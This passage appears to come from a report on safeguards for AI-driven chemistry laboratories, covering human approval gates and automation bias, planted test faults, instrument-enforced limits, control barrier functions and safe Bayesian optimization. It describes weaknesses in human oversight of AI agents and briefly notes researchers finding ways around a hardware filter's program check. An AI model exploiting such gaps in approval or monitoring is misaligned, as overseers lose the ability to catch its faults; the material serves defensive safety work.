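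The selector then proposes putting 1 millilitre in one vial. This is only a fifth of the cap, but it could add 20 atmospheres of pressure and burst the vial. The cap alone would prevent this only if it were below half a millilitre, which is enough for just four ordinary vials. The laboratory needs a separate limit on the dose in each vial, preferably enforced by the equipment itself.

### What a run of approvals proves

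Approval gates are meant to catch the single bad experiment that a budget cap lets through. They also produce a record, but a long run of approvals does not prove that the selector no longer needs a reviewer.

Suppose the chemist reviews 1,000 proposals in a month and approves 990 of them. Let p be the share of proposals that are faulty and c the chance that the chemist catches a faulty one. If the chemist never rejects a sound proposal, then

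approval rate = 1 − p × c

An approval rate of 99 per cent means that p × c, the fraction of proposals that are faulty times the fraction of those the chemist catches, is 0.01. For 1,000 proposals, the same approval record would result if 10 were faulty and the chemist caught them all, or if 100 were faulty and the chemist caught 10 while the robot ran the other 90.

People who work with software agents seem to approve the agents' actions for reasons other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31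 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

### How often reviewers catch faults

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Several recent experiments have measured it by giving people bad output.

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) rejected the one clearly dangerous command that each saw among their ordinary approval requests. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The chemist in the vial laboratory reviews 50 proposals every day.

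These figures may not apply directly to a chemist, because the testers were working in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic was also using the study to promote an automatic reviewer, which caught 89 per cent of the same commands. The decline within a session is perhaps more informative than the overall rate, since the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

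Expertise helps people resist bad AI advice, but not always enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six fictional cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate such advice critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

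*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that resembles the way people gradually come to trust a selector. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers.

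Other studies have found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with one from the general public, and found that 9.0 per cent of one and 3.9 per cent of the other followed incorrect advice. Rejecting correct advice was more common in both samples. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when domain experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that did not find it.

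A chemist who reviews vials for a living is closer to those experts than to Anthropic's testers. But the radiologists were experts too, and the chemist may pay less attention to the fiftieth approval of the day than to the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. Approving a vial takes one click, but rejecting it might mean explaining why and finding something else to run. Catch rates vary so much between studies that a laboratory would have to measure its own.

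### Planting faulty proposals

A laboratory can measure how well an approval gate works by putting some faulty proposals into the chemist's queue and counting how many the chemist rejects. For example, a proposal could use more catalyst than the laboratory has in stock, or combine a temperature and a reaction time that the vial cannot withstand. The software has to discard every planted proposal, even if the chemist approves it. In Anthropic's study, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

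Suppose the laboratory plants 20 faulty proposals during a month in which the chemist also rejects 10 faulty proposals from the optimizer. If the chemist catches 19 of the planted proposals, the catch rate is about 95 per cent, which implies that the optimizer made about 11 faulty proposals. If the chemist catches only two, the catch rate is about 10 per cent, which implies that the optimizer made about 100 faulty proposals and the robot ran 90 of them.

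Twenty planted faults are enough to distinguish an attentive chemist from an inattentive one, but too few to estimate how many real faults the inattentive one missed. Two catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate from about 1 to 32 per cent, so the number of real faults could be from about 30 to about 800. Both estimates also assume that the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the planted faults are easier to spot, the test will overstate the reviewer's catch rate. The test also can't measure how well the reviewer catches kinds of faults that its designers didn't think of.

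The proportion of planted faults also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 960 proposals to judge, half of them faulty. They note that reviewers who rarely see a fault may behave differently, because habit becomes the main danger. A realistic test must therefore keep planted faults rare, which makes it slow. It should also record how many sound proposals the chemist rejects, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

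A chemist may miss a fault because of automation bias or because they do not know that the conditions are dangerous. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, separates the two by having reviewers make a judgement before they see the system's advice, then counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. The vial laboratory could ask the chemist whether two hours at 118 °C is safe before revealing that the optimizer has proposed it.

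Planted faults can test whole reports as well as single proposals. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a study in which researchers put 36 errors into an agent-written paper. Every reviewer received the same corrupted paper and code, but only some had AI audit agents, so comparing the groups could show whether the agents helped.

If the chemist turns out to catch few of the optimizer's mistakes, removing the approval gate would give up little protection, but this wouldn't be evidence that the optimizer is safe. The months of approvals would contain almost no information about the optimizer, and the laboratory would have had less protection than its staff thought.

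### Making the gate work better

The information shown to reviewers considerably affects what they approve. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved 55 per cent of faulty proposals when they saw a bare approval prompt, and 32.5 per cent when they saw the exact action, the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier steps. When a summary of what the action would do in combination with the earlier steps was added, they approved 24.2 per cent. The benefit of the summary itself is uncertain, because the plausible range for the difference between these last two figures includes zero. Approvals of sound proposals also fell, from 91.7 per cent with the bare prompt to 85.8 per cent with the summary.

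The summary helps the chemist catch a problem that is easy to miss when approving one vial at a time. Fifty vials may each use a reasonable amount of catalyst but together use up the supply another group needs.

Asking for approval less often may also help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the agent's plans. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, which gives some support to the Toronto arrangement of one approval for a whole campaign. It does not show that they catch more faults, because people may reject a plan over taste rather than danger.

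Written rules reduce reliance on a supervisor's attention only if they allow or forbid an action without asking the supervisor. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these excessive actions 40.3 per cent of the time. Another group first wrote standing rules, each of which could allow a kind of action, forbid it or require the assistant to ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions the assistant asked about.

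The group with rules blocked less than the group without them. Yan did not establish why the group with rules approved so much, and the participants were supervising an e-mail assistant, so the result may not apply to chemists. But a temperature rule that sends every request above 110 °C back to the chemist is also an approval gate, and it may stop very little when the chemist is busy.

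## Fixed safety limits enforced at the instrument

A heater's own controller can enforce a temperature limit equally reliably on every request, however busy the chemist is. *Safe-SDL*, the framework that grades laboratories by human attention, combines three safeguards of this kind: written operating limits, a controller that corrects dangerous commands, and a sequence of checks around each experiment. People set these limits in advance, whereas some optimizers estimate their constraints from data.

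The selector must not be able to edit the limits. In *PUDA* (2026), a control system for laboratory hardware, an agent chooses named commands and fills in their parameters, but only human-reviewed driver code can operate a device. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coating machine whose interlocks apply equally to the agent and to the operator's control panel.

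### Limits as inequalities

*Safe-SDL* describes the state of a laboratory as x, a list of quantities such as temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of material. Each operating limit is a function c_i that must not rise above zero, so the permitted states are

C = {x : c_i(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

Suppose the vial laboratory is running its reaction with hydrogen peroxide, and the chemist lowers the temperature ceiling from 120 to 80 °C and allows at most 0.3 millilitres of peroxide per vial. If T is the temperature and v the dose, the limits are

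T − 80 ≤ 0
v − 0.3 ≤ 0

A vial at 75 °C with the usual 0.1 millilitres gives −5 and −0.2, so the experiment may run. The dangerous 1-millilitre dose gives +0.7 on the second inequality, and the software blocks it no matter how high a yield the optimizer predicts. Other inequalities can keep a robot arm out of an area, keep incompatible chemicals apart, or keep the stock of a solvent below the fire code's maximum.

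Checking only the current state can leave too little time to act. A vial at 79.9 °C is within an 80 °C limit, but if it is warming by 5 °C per minute, it will exceed the limit in just over a second.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function deals with this by restricting how fast the system may approach a limit. Let h(x) measure the remaining margin, so that h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In *Safe-SDL*, the state changes according to

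dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f is what the system does by itself, u is the command, and g is the effect of the command. The basic condition, in its commonest form, is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. A system that starts inside the safe set and always meets this condition stays inside.

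For the vial, h = 80 − T. Ignore any heat from the reaction for now, and let u be the heating rate, so that dh/dt = −u. At 75 °C the margin is 5 °C. If γ is 0.1 per minute, then

−u ≥ −0.1 × 5
u ≤ 0.5 °C per minute

If the selector requests a heating rate of 2 °C per minute, the controller reduces it to 0.5 °C per minute. At 60 °C, where the margin is 20 °C, the controller would allow the full rate, and at 79 °C it would reduce the rate to 0.1 °C per minute. If the selector keeps requesting 2 °C per minute, the vial reaches about 78.2 °C after ten minutes and 79.8 °C after thirty, but never reaches 80 °C.

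The controller changes the command as little as possible. Of all the commands that satisfy the condition, it picks the u that minimises

‖u − u_AI‖²

where u_AI is what the selector requested. When several limits apply, the command has to satisfy all of them at once.

Even a small correction changes the experiment. For example, heating from 60 to 79 °C takes nine and a half minutes at the requested rate but about thirty minutes under the barrier. An optimizer that receives the yield without the true temperature record will attribute the yield to the requested heating profile instead of the one the sample actually went through.

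The method also requires that a safe command exist. Suppose the reaction itself warms the vial by 0.8 °C per minute. At 75 °C the total warming rate may not exceed 0.5 °C per minute, so the controller has to cool the vial by at least 0.3 °C per minute, and at 80 °C by at least 0.8. If the equipment can cool by only 0.2 °C per minute, no command will hold the limit, and h does not qualify as a barrier function for that vial.

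### The transaction around each experiment

The barrier condition assumes continuous measurement and control, but a laboratory mostly works through separate instructions such as "add the catalyst". *Safe-SDL* therefore treats each operation as a transaction, as a bank's database treats a transfer:

1. The selector creates a request, and the software records it.
2. The software locks the equipment and materials involved and reads their current state.
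3. A simulation runs the whole operation, including the path from the present state to the target.
4. The software tests the simulated path against the operating limits and the safe set.
5. If the path passes, the equipment executes the operation while sensors watch for departures from the prediction.
6. The software confirms that the laboratory reached the intended state, then releases the locks.

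A failed test or execution aborts the transaction. *Safe-SDL* illustrates this with a planner that issues a command to inject all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the planner proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The revised plan passes because the reaction releases heat no faster than the cooling can remove it.

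Confirmation matters because a machine may acknowledge a command without having carried it out. Penkov and colleagues found that commands to the coating machine returned successfully as soon as the control software accepted them, before the machine had acted. The software discarded one form of command without reporting an error, so a power supply appeared to the caller to be on when it was still off.

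Unlike a bank's database, which can restore the old balance when a transaction fails halfway, a robot can't take peroxide back out of a mixture. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the *Safe-SDL* group, proposes labeling such steps as irreversible so that the software could require a higher level of approval or forbid automatic retries.

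### Where the protection fails

A limit protects only against hazards the laboratory measures. The barrier could hold a vial below 80 °C while decomposing peroxide raised the pressure, and without a pressure sensor the controller would not respond. *PREVENT* (2025) points out that the laser and force sensors usually fitted to mobile robots in chemistry laboratories cannot detect spills, stray vials or contaminated gloves on the robots' route.

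The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the controller's model. Suppose the model assumes that the reaction gives off no heat when it actually adds 0.8 °C per minute. If the vial starts at 75 °C and the selector keeps requesting 2 °C per minute, the vial passes 80 °C in about five minutes and settles near 88 °C, even though the controller applies its formula perfectly and can cool as fast as the formula requires.

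Google researchers encountered a less dangerous version of this problem on a real liquid-handling robot. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates every block of commands before the robot runs it. The simulation caught an agent trying to lower eight pipette tips, spanning 72.0 millimetres, into a trough 71.2 millimetres long. It did not predict that some tips would press against the bottom of a well and become partly blocked, or that a film of dye inside used tips would add 41 per cent to one transfer. People and agents found these faults afterwards from measurements and video.

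Failures of the checks are harder to notice when a material is wrongly identified, because the software applies the right rules to the wrong substance. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made a by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance as a second measurement, since it distinguishes molecules by structure.

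Some reactions are faster than the controller. If a thermometer reports every ten seconds and a runaway reaction warms a vial by 60 °C per minute, the vial can go from 75 to 85 °C between two readings. Even after an abort, the coating machine took about 30 seconds to shut down. *Safe-SDL* gives the extreme example of flash heating, which can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. When the controller cannot respond in time, protection has to come from the design of the experiment, through small quantities (such as the 0.3-millilitre limit on peroxide), limited energy and relief valves that open without software.

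### Screening for chemical and biological hazards

Temperature and pressure limits don't restrict what the laboratory makes. *Safe-SDL* describes how ChemCrow, a language-model chemistry agent, checks requested compounds against lists of controlled substances and weapons precursors, and stops a prohibited request before planning begins. ChemCrow also uses standard hazard classes to warn about likely explosives or block their synthesis.

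A list of prohibited compounds misses anything nobody has thought to add. An allow-list is stricter, because the equipment will handle only materials that someone has approved, and *Safe-SDL* recommends enforcing one at the hardware as a second line of defence in case someone manipulates the language model. But permitted ingredients can still make a dangerous product, so the laboratory has to screen both the ingredients and the product. In the vial laboratory, where the optimizer varies three numbers, the chemist could do this once for each set of reagents, but if an agent chooses its own reagents, every request needs screening.

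Operational safety concerns harm from running the experiment, such as a burst vial or a robot striking someone, while biosecurity concerns people obtaining or releasing a dangerous organism or molecule, by accident or on purpose. A laboratory could grow a pathogen at a steady 37 °C in an intact plate without exceeding any limit on temperature, pressure or motion.

Delley and colleagues use a simulation gate to check for mechanical hazards and incompatible chemicals, and they plan separate screening for DNA and RNA synthesis. The screening would track what a protocol assembles and send suspicious cases to a screening service. Comparing sequences with those of known pathogens may not be enough, since generative models can design a sequence that works like a dangerous one but looks quite different, so the screening would also consider what a sequence does.

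### Tests on physical equipment

*Safe-SDL* offers little evidence that its safeguards work together. It relies largely on systems that other groups built, and it leaves deployment results to later versions. It calls the catalyst case a documented intervention, but presents it as an illustrated timeline without naming the reaction or reporting measured temperatures. The mathematics of barrier functions is sound given its assumptions, but it is doubtful whether a chemistry laboratory meets them.

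The later paper by Zhang and colleagues specifies a monitor for temperature, contact force and the robot's distance from glassware. The monitor would block further actions and start a safe response when any margin became too small. The group has built the basic control software, but its hardware safety statistics "remain pending". Other tests have used simulated equipment. *APEXA* (2026), a system for synchrotron work, was tested on 50 unsafe motor-control scenarios with a simulated controller, and *LabGuard* (2026) tested written laboratory rules as runtime checks entirely in simulation.

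The best evidence from physical hardware comes from outside chemistry. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, let an agent write control programs for a laboratory that traps single ions. Before a program runs on the apparatus, a filter simulates it and compares every voltage, frequency and pulse with the limits for that device. The filter blocks any value outside those limits and refers any device without stated limits to a person. The agent calibrated the live apparatus under this filter, so the limits left it enough freedom to do useful work. The researchers also attacked the filter and found ways around its initial check of the program's text.

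Wang and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Their simulated light detector always counts zero photons, so a program that behaves differently when it detects photons could contain commands that the simulation never ran. The filter rejects the obvious programs of this kind but may miss disguised ones. It also stores which programs have passed, so an operator who tightens a limit has to cancel the old approvals by hand. The group protected the oven that supplies atoms more simply, by giving the agent no connection to it.

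These physical systems used fixed bounds, interlocks and simulation. None used a control barrier function, and there may be no published test of one in a working chemistry laboratory.

A month without accidents is weak evidence that safety limits work if the selector never requested anything dangerous, so a laboratory can test its limits by deliberately causing faults. The vial laboratory could fill a vial with water, warm it to 75 °C, request 2 °C per minute and check that the heater delivers 0.5. It could then unplug the thermometer and see whether heating stops. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting four results: how often the system breaks a limit, how many dangerous commands it stops, how many safe ones it stops by mistake, and how long it takes to reach a safe state after a fault.

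### Grounds for promotion

Tested limits are a good reason to remove the approvals that guard against the same hazards. If a limit reliably keeps the heater from exceeding 80 °C, the chemist no longer needs to read every proposal to catch overheating. The chemist would still need to check for hazards the limits do not cover, such as an unfamiliar mixture that might release toxic gas.

This evidence is about the equipment, so much of it should still apply if the selector changes. The *APEXA* tests used four different language models to check that the same gate worked whichever model issued the commands.

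The limits do not test whether a permitted choice is a good one. The agent on Penkov and colleagues' coating machine had to make an X-ray mirror from alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, with each pair of layers 6.85 nanometres thick. Its recipe passed every safety check, but the first mirror's layer spacing was wrong by 20 per cent. The checks had no model of how the layers grow, so only X-ray measurements could reveal the error. After two rounds of feedback from those measurements, the error fell to 0.79 per cent, well within the researchers' agreed tolerance of 3 per cent.

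## Safe Bayesian optimization and what its guarantees cover

People can fix a safety limit in advance only if they know roughly which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the chemist in the vial laboratory switches to a reaction that gives off gas, and nobody has measured how much. The chemist knows what pressure a vial can withstand, but not which temperatures, catalyst loadings and reaction times would push the pressure past that limit. A very low temperature ceiling would be safe but might rule out the best conditions. The alternative is to let the optimizer learn which conditions are safe while it searches for a high yield.

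Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for optimizing experimental conditions without breaking a safety limit during the search. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) gives the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must not pass a critical threshold in any experiment. The problem is easy when the constraint has a known formula, because software can check each proposal beforehand, but hard when the only way to find out whether conditions are safe is to try them.

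### SafeOpt step by step

The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their version maximises a function f while keeping f itself above a safety threshold h. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2023) extended the method to several constraints separate from the objective. The vial laboratory needs this extension because its objective is still the yield, but its constraint is the pressure margin, which is the pressure the vial can withstand minus the highest pressure during the reaction. The margin must not fall below zero, so h = 0.

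SafeOpt cannot start until the chemist supplies a seed, at least one set of conditions already known to be safe. A few earlier runs at 50 °C would be enough.

The software then fits a Gaussian process to the measured margins, just as the ordinary optimizer does for yields. A multiplier m turns the predicted mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) into a lower and an upper confidence bound:

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − mσ(x)
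u(x) = μ(x) + mσ(x)

The simplest rule admits x to the safe set if ℓ(x) ≥ h. Suppose m is 2, and the model predicts a margin of 3.0 bar with a standard deviation of 0.8 at 60 °C, and 1.5 bar with a standard deviation of 1.0 at 70 °C. Then

60 °C: 3.0 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4 bar, so the software admits it
70 °C: 1.5 − 2 × 1.0 = −0.5 bar, so the software refuses it

The model predicts that the vial will survive at 70 °C, but the software rejects that temperature because the prediction is too uncertain, with about a 7 per cent chance that the true margin is below zero.

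Sui and colleagues' main version also uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is the steepest slope the function can have. Conditions at a distance d from a point x in the safe set qualify if

ℓ(x) − L × d ≥ h

If the margin can fall by at most 0.2 bar per degree, the lower bound of 1.4 bar at 60 °C certifies temperatures up to 67 °C, but not 70 °C.

SafeOpt next picks an experiment that could either find a better yield or enlarge the safe set. It lists the safe conditions that could still give the best yield, and those that might certify new conditions if their safety margins were as large as the upper bound allows. The upper bound at 60 °C is 4.6 bar, and a margin that large would certify conditions up to 23 degrees away, so 60 °C belongs on the second list. SafeOpt then picks the most uncertain conditions from the two lists combined.

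Suppose the robot runs an experiment at 60 °C and measures a margin of 3.2 bar. The updated model might predict 1.8 bar at 70 °C with a standard deviation of 0.7. The lower bound there rises to 0.4 bar, so 70 °C becomes available.

SafeOpt can reach only conditions it can certify as safe, step by step, from the seed. If the best yield is at 110 °C but every route there passes through conditions that burst the vial, SafeOpt will never find it. Sui and colleagues therefore compare their method with the best safely reachable point rather than the best point overall.

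One test of SafeOpt used film ratings and treated a film that the user disliked as unsafe. For one user, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi*, and its first four suggestions all scored above the safety threshold, while an ordinary optimizer's fourth suggestion did not. Another test used recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries to choose settings for electrical stimulation. SafeOpt rarely made an unsafe choice in either test, but both used existing data, so an unsafe choice could not have caused harm.

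### What the theorem promises

The guarantee depends on the multiplier. Sui and colleagues set it to √β_t, where

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of the experiment, δ is the failure probability the user will accept, and γ_t measures how much t experiments could reveal about the function. B is an upper bound on the square of the function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm. This norm is a single number that measures how sharply and how often the function varies, relative to the chosen kernel. A jagged function has a larger norm than a gently sloping one.

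With this multiplier, the theorem promises that

Pr[f(x_t) ≥ h for every experiment t] ≥ 1 − δ

It requires all of the following to be true:

- the seed is safe
- the function is never steeper than L
- its squared norm, under the kernel in the model, is at most B
- the measurement noise averages zero, whatever happened in earlier experiments, and never exceeds a known size

The guarantee is strong in one respect, since δ covers the whole campaign rather than each experiment separately. But in this theorem the function is fixed and only the measurements are random. A δ of 5 per cent is therefore the largest chance that noise will mislead a model whose assumptions are all correct. It does not account for the chance that the chemist chose the wrong kernel or guessed the norm badly.

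The multiplier is also very large, at about 90 for the first experiment with δ = 0.05, B = 10 and γ_t = 1. The lower bound at 60 °C would then be 3.0 − 90 × 0.8, or −69 bar, and the software would not select any experiment beyond the seed, so experimenters have to use a smaller multiplier.

### Multipliers set by habit

In practice, researchers often choose the multiplier by rule of thumb. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found published work that fixed it at 2, 3 or 4. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of this kind, and they infer that the original experiments did too. Choosing the multiplier this way invalidates the guarantee. In the vial laboratory, 60 °C would count as safe with a multiplier of 2 or 3 but not with 4.

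Fiedler and colleagues point to an older result that gives a more practical multiplier:

m_t = B′ + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

B′ is a bound on the norm itself, R bounds the strength of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and K is a table of the kernel's similarity values for each pair of past experiments. The user has to supply B′ and R, and a computer can evaluate the rest of the formula. The determinant is 1 before any data arrive, so if R equals √λ and δ is 0.05, the second term starts at 2.45. A multiplier of 2 is then smaller than the formula requires, even for a function with a norm of zero.

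To see how much this matters, the group generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. They set δ to 1 per cent in the versions that used it.

| How the algorithm judged safety | Runs that broke the limit, average | Runs that broke the limit, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
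| Computed multiplier, norm guessed as 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Computed multiplier, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Computed multiplier, norm guessed as 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| Slope and noise bounds only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

The theorem's guarantee applies to every function that meets its conditions, so the worst function is a fairer test of it than the average. The average failure rate was 3.95 per cent, within the 5 per cent a laboratory might have planned for, but on the worst function more than a quarter of runs broke the limit. A laboratory has only one reaction and cannot know whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

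The correct multiplier prevented every violation but left nearly a third of the runs stuck at the start. Doubling the norm as a precaution left two-thirds stuck. A user therefore needs a fairly accurate value of the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody currently knows how to derive one from realistic prior knowledge except in trivial cases. A chemist may know that a reaction speeds up with temperature, but can't tell from that whether its norm is 2.5 or 20.

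### A model that is too smooth

A related problem comes from the kernel's length scale, which sets how far apart two temperatures can be before a result at one stops being informative about the other. If the length scale is too long, the modeled function is smoother than the real one, and the model's uncertainty shrinks too quickly.

Suppose an over-smooth model predicts the same 1.5 bar margin at 70 °C but gives a standard deviation of 0.5 bar instead of 1.0. The lower bound is now 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 bar, so the software allows the conditions it previously rejected. Under this model, the chance of a negative margin is about 0.1 per cent, even though the vial itself has not changed.

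Fiedler and colleagues tested a length scale four times too long, this time with the computed multiplier and the correct norm. They report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs but 9.43 per cent for the worst function, which is inconsistent because an average cannot exceed the worst case. Either figure is about ten times the 1 per cent they had allowed.

Optimizers commonly estimate the length scale from the data as they go, which is risky when measurements are few. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) compared SafeOpt with an ordinary constrained optimizer in simulations of a motor-driven axis. With tuned model settings, SafeOpt broke the constraints more often than the ordinary optimizer because it sampled near the edge of the safe region to expand it. Holding the settings fixed reduced the violations but slowed the search. For the real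 machine, the researchers chose the ordinary optimizer and added separate safety measures.

### Runaway reactions

Chemical behavior can change too abruptly for the smoothness assumption to hold. In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat. Even slightly above a certain temperature, the vial can no longer lose heat quickly enough to remain stable.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of such a threshold in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. A system's distance from equilibrium is multiplied by a setting, *a*, at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance is about 22,000 times smaller if *a* is 0.9999 and about 22,000 times larger if *a* is 1.0001. Because such a small change in *a* changes the outcome so much, the function's norm is very large near the threshold.

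Suppose the true pressure margin in the vial laboratory is 3.0 bar at 60 °C and falls by 0.15 bar per degree up to 68 °C, then by 4 bar per degree above that. Every measurement below 68 °C fits a straight line that predicts a margin of 1.5 bar at 70 °C, but the true margin there is −6.2 bar. More measurements below 68 °C would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting this error.

A conservative bound on the slope would prevent this but slow the search. If the chemist sets L to 4 bar per degree, a lower bound of 1.4 bar certifies only another third of a degree as safe. The optimizer would need many experiments to cross a range where the slope is mostly gentle, and might use up its allotted experiments before learning anything useful about the yield.

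### Drifting sensors

Sensor drift can also violate the noise assumption, and it is harder to notice. Suppose the pressure gauge drifts until it reads 0.5 bar too low. The laboratory would then overestimate every margin by 0.5 bar, so a vial with an apparent margin of 0.3 bar would already be 0.2 bar over the limit. Repeating the measurement wouldn't help, because the errors no longer average zero.

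Unlike a faulty gauge, a catalyst that loses activity over a week is a real change in the chemistry, which accurate measurements can reveal. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) adapts SafeOpt to functions that change over time by including time in the kernel, so that old results count for less. This method might suit the ageing catalyst, but it cannot correct a faulty gauge. The laboratory would have to check the gauge against a known pressure between runs and stop the campaign if the reading were off by more than the noise bound.

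Accurate measurements do not make a safe optimizer reliable if its model has other faults. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) tested SafeOpt on a simulated flow reactor, where it chose the temperature and acidity over 50 rounds. SafeOpt met its safety target only when the measurements were noisy enough. A model narrows its bounds faster when noise is low, so a mistake in its other assumptions may have mattered more. The paper's conformal method met the target at every noise level. However, the target was a maximum rate of violations, and a laboratory may not want to accept any violations if they could burst a vial.

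### Bounding the slope or estimating the norm

Researchers have tried two main ways around the unknown norm. Fiedler and colleagues stop using it for safety. Their method, LoSBO, needs only a bound L on the slope and a bound E on the size of the measurement error. After a measurement y, it certifies conditions at a distance d if

y − E − L × d ≥ h

For example, if a vial at 60 °C has a measured margin of 3.2 bar, E is 0.3 bar and L is 0.2 bar per degree, the software certifies temperatures up to 14.5 degrees higher. The true margin at 60 °C is at least 2.9 bar, and falling by at most 0.2 bar per degree, it cannot reach zero within that range. If both bounds are right, this guarantee is deterministic and has no δ. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe conditions to try, but a bad model can only waste experiments.

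LoSBO broke no limits in the tests and hardly ever got stuck, as the last row of the table shows. However, Fiedler and colleagues had calculated the steepest slope of each artificial function and added 10 per cent. A chemist can't calculate that slope for a new reaction, and estimating it from experiments doesn't solve the problem because those experiments would already have to be safe.

Tokmak and colleagues similarly object that the bounds on slope and noise are both unknown and that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They estimate the norm instead. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, allowing for noise, and calculates the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms and uses the next largest as its bound. As data accumulate, the random functions differ less and the bound tightens.

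In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimated norm was too low for only two. The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the true function. They generated their test functions in much the same way as the random functions, so the test didn't show what happens when that belief is wrong. It could well be wrong for a reaction that is mild up to 68 °C and then runs away.

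They also estimate the norm separately in small regions around past experiments, arguing that an algorithm that stays where it is safe doesn't need to know how rough the function is elsewhere. These local estimates let the algorithm explore more quickly, and relying on them is probably reasonable for many machines. They are less reassuring for a runaway reaction, because there it matters most to know where the function becomes rough.

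*PACSBO* (2024) was an earlier attempt to estimate the RKHS norm from data, and *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) proposes another method. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends safe optimization to other kinds of measurement noise, and repeats the criticism that fixed multipliers leave the guarantees without practical meaning.

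For a chemistry laboratory, the slope bound seems the better basis for giving the selector authority, mainly because people can usefully debate whether it holds, which is hard to imagine for a claim that the norm is below 10. A safety officer can ask why the pressure should never rise by more than 0.2 bar per degree, and the chemist can answer with calorimetry, which measures the heat a reaction releases.

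A third approach uses feedback control instead of learning the constraint. In *ECCBO*, Krishnamoorthy (2024) has simple controllers hold the constrained quantity at a chosen value while the optimizer searches for the best value. This achieved no cumulative violation in a simulated reactor without assuming anything about the Gaussian process. It suits continuous reactors, where a controller can adjust a flow or open a valve, better than sealed vials, which can't be vented.

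### Trials on physical equipment

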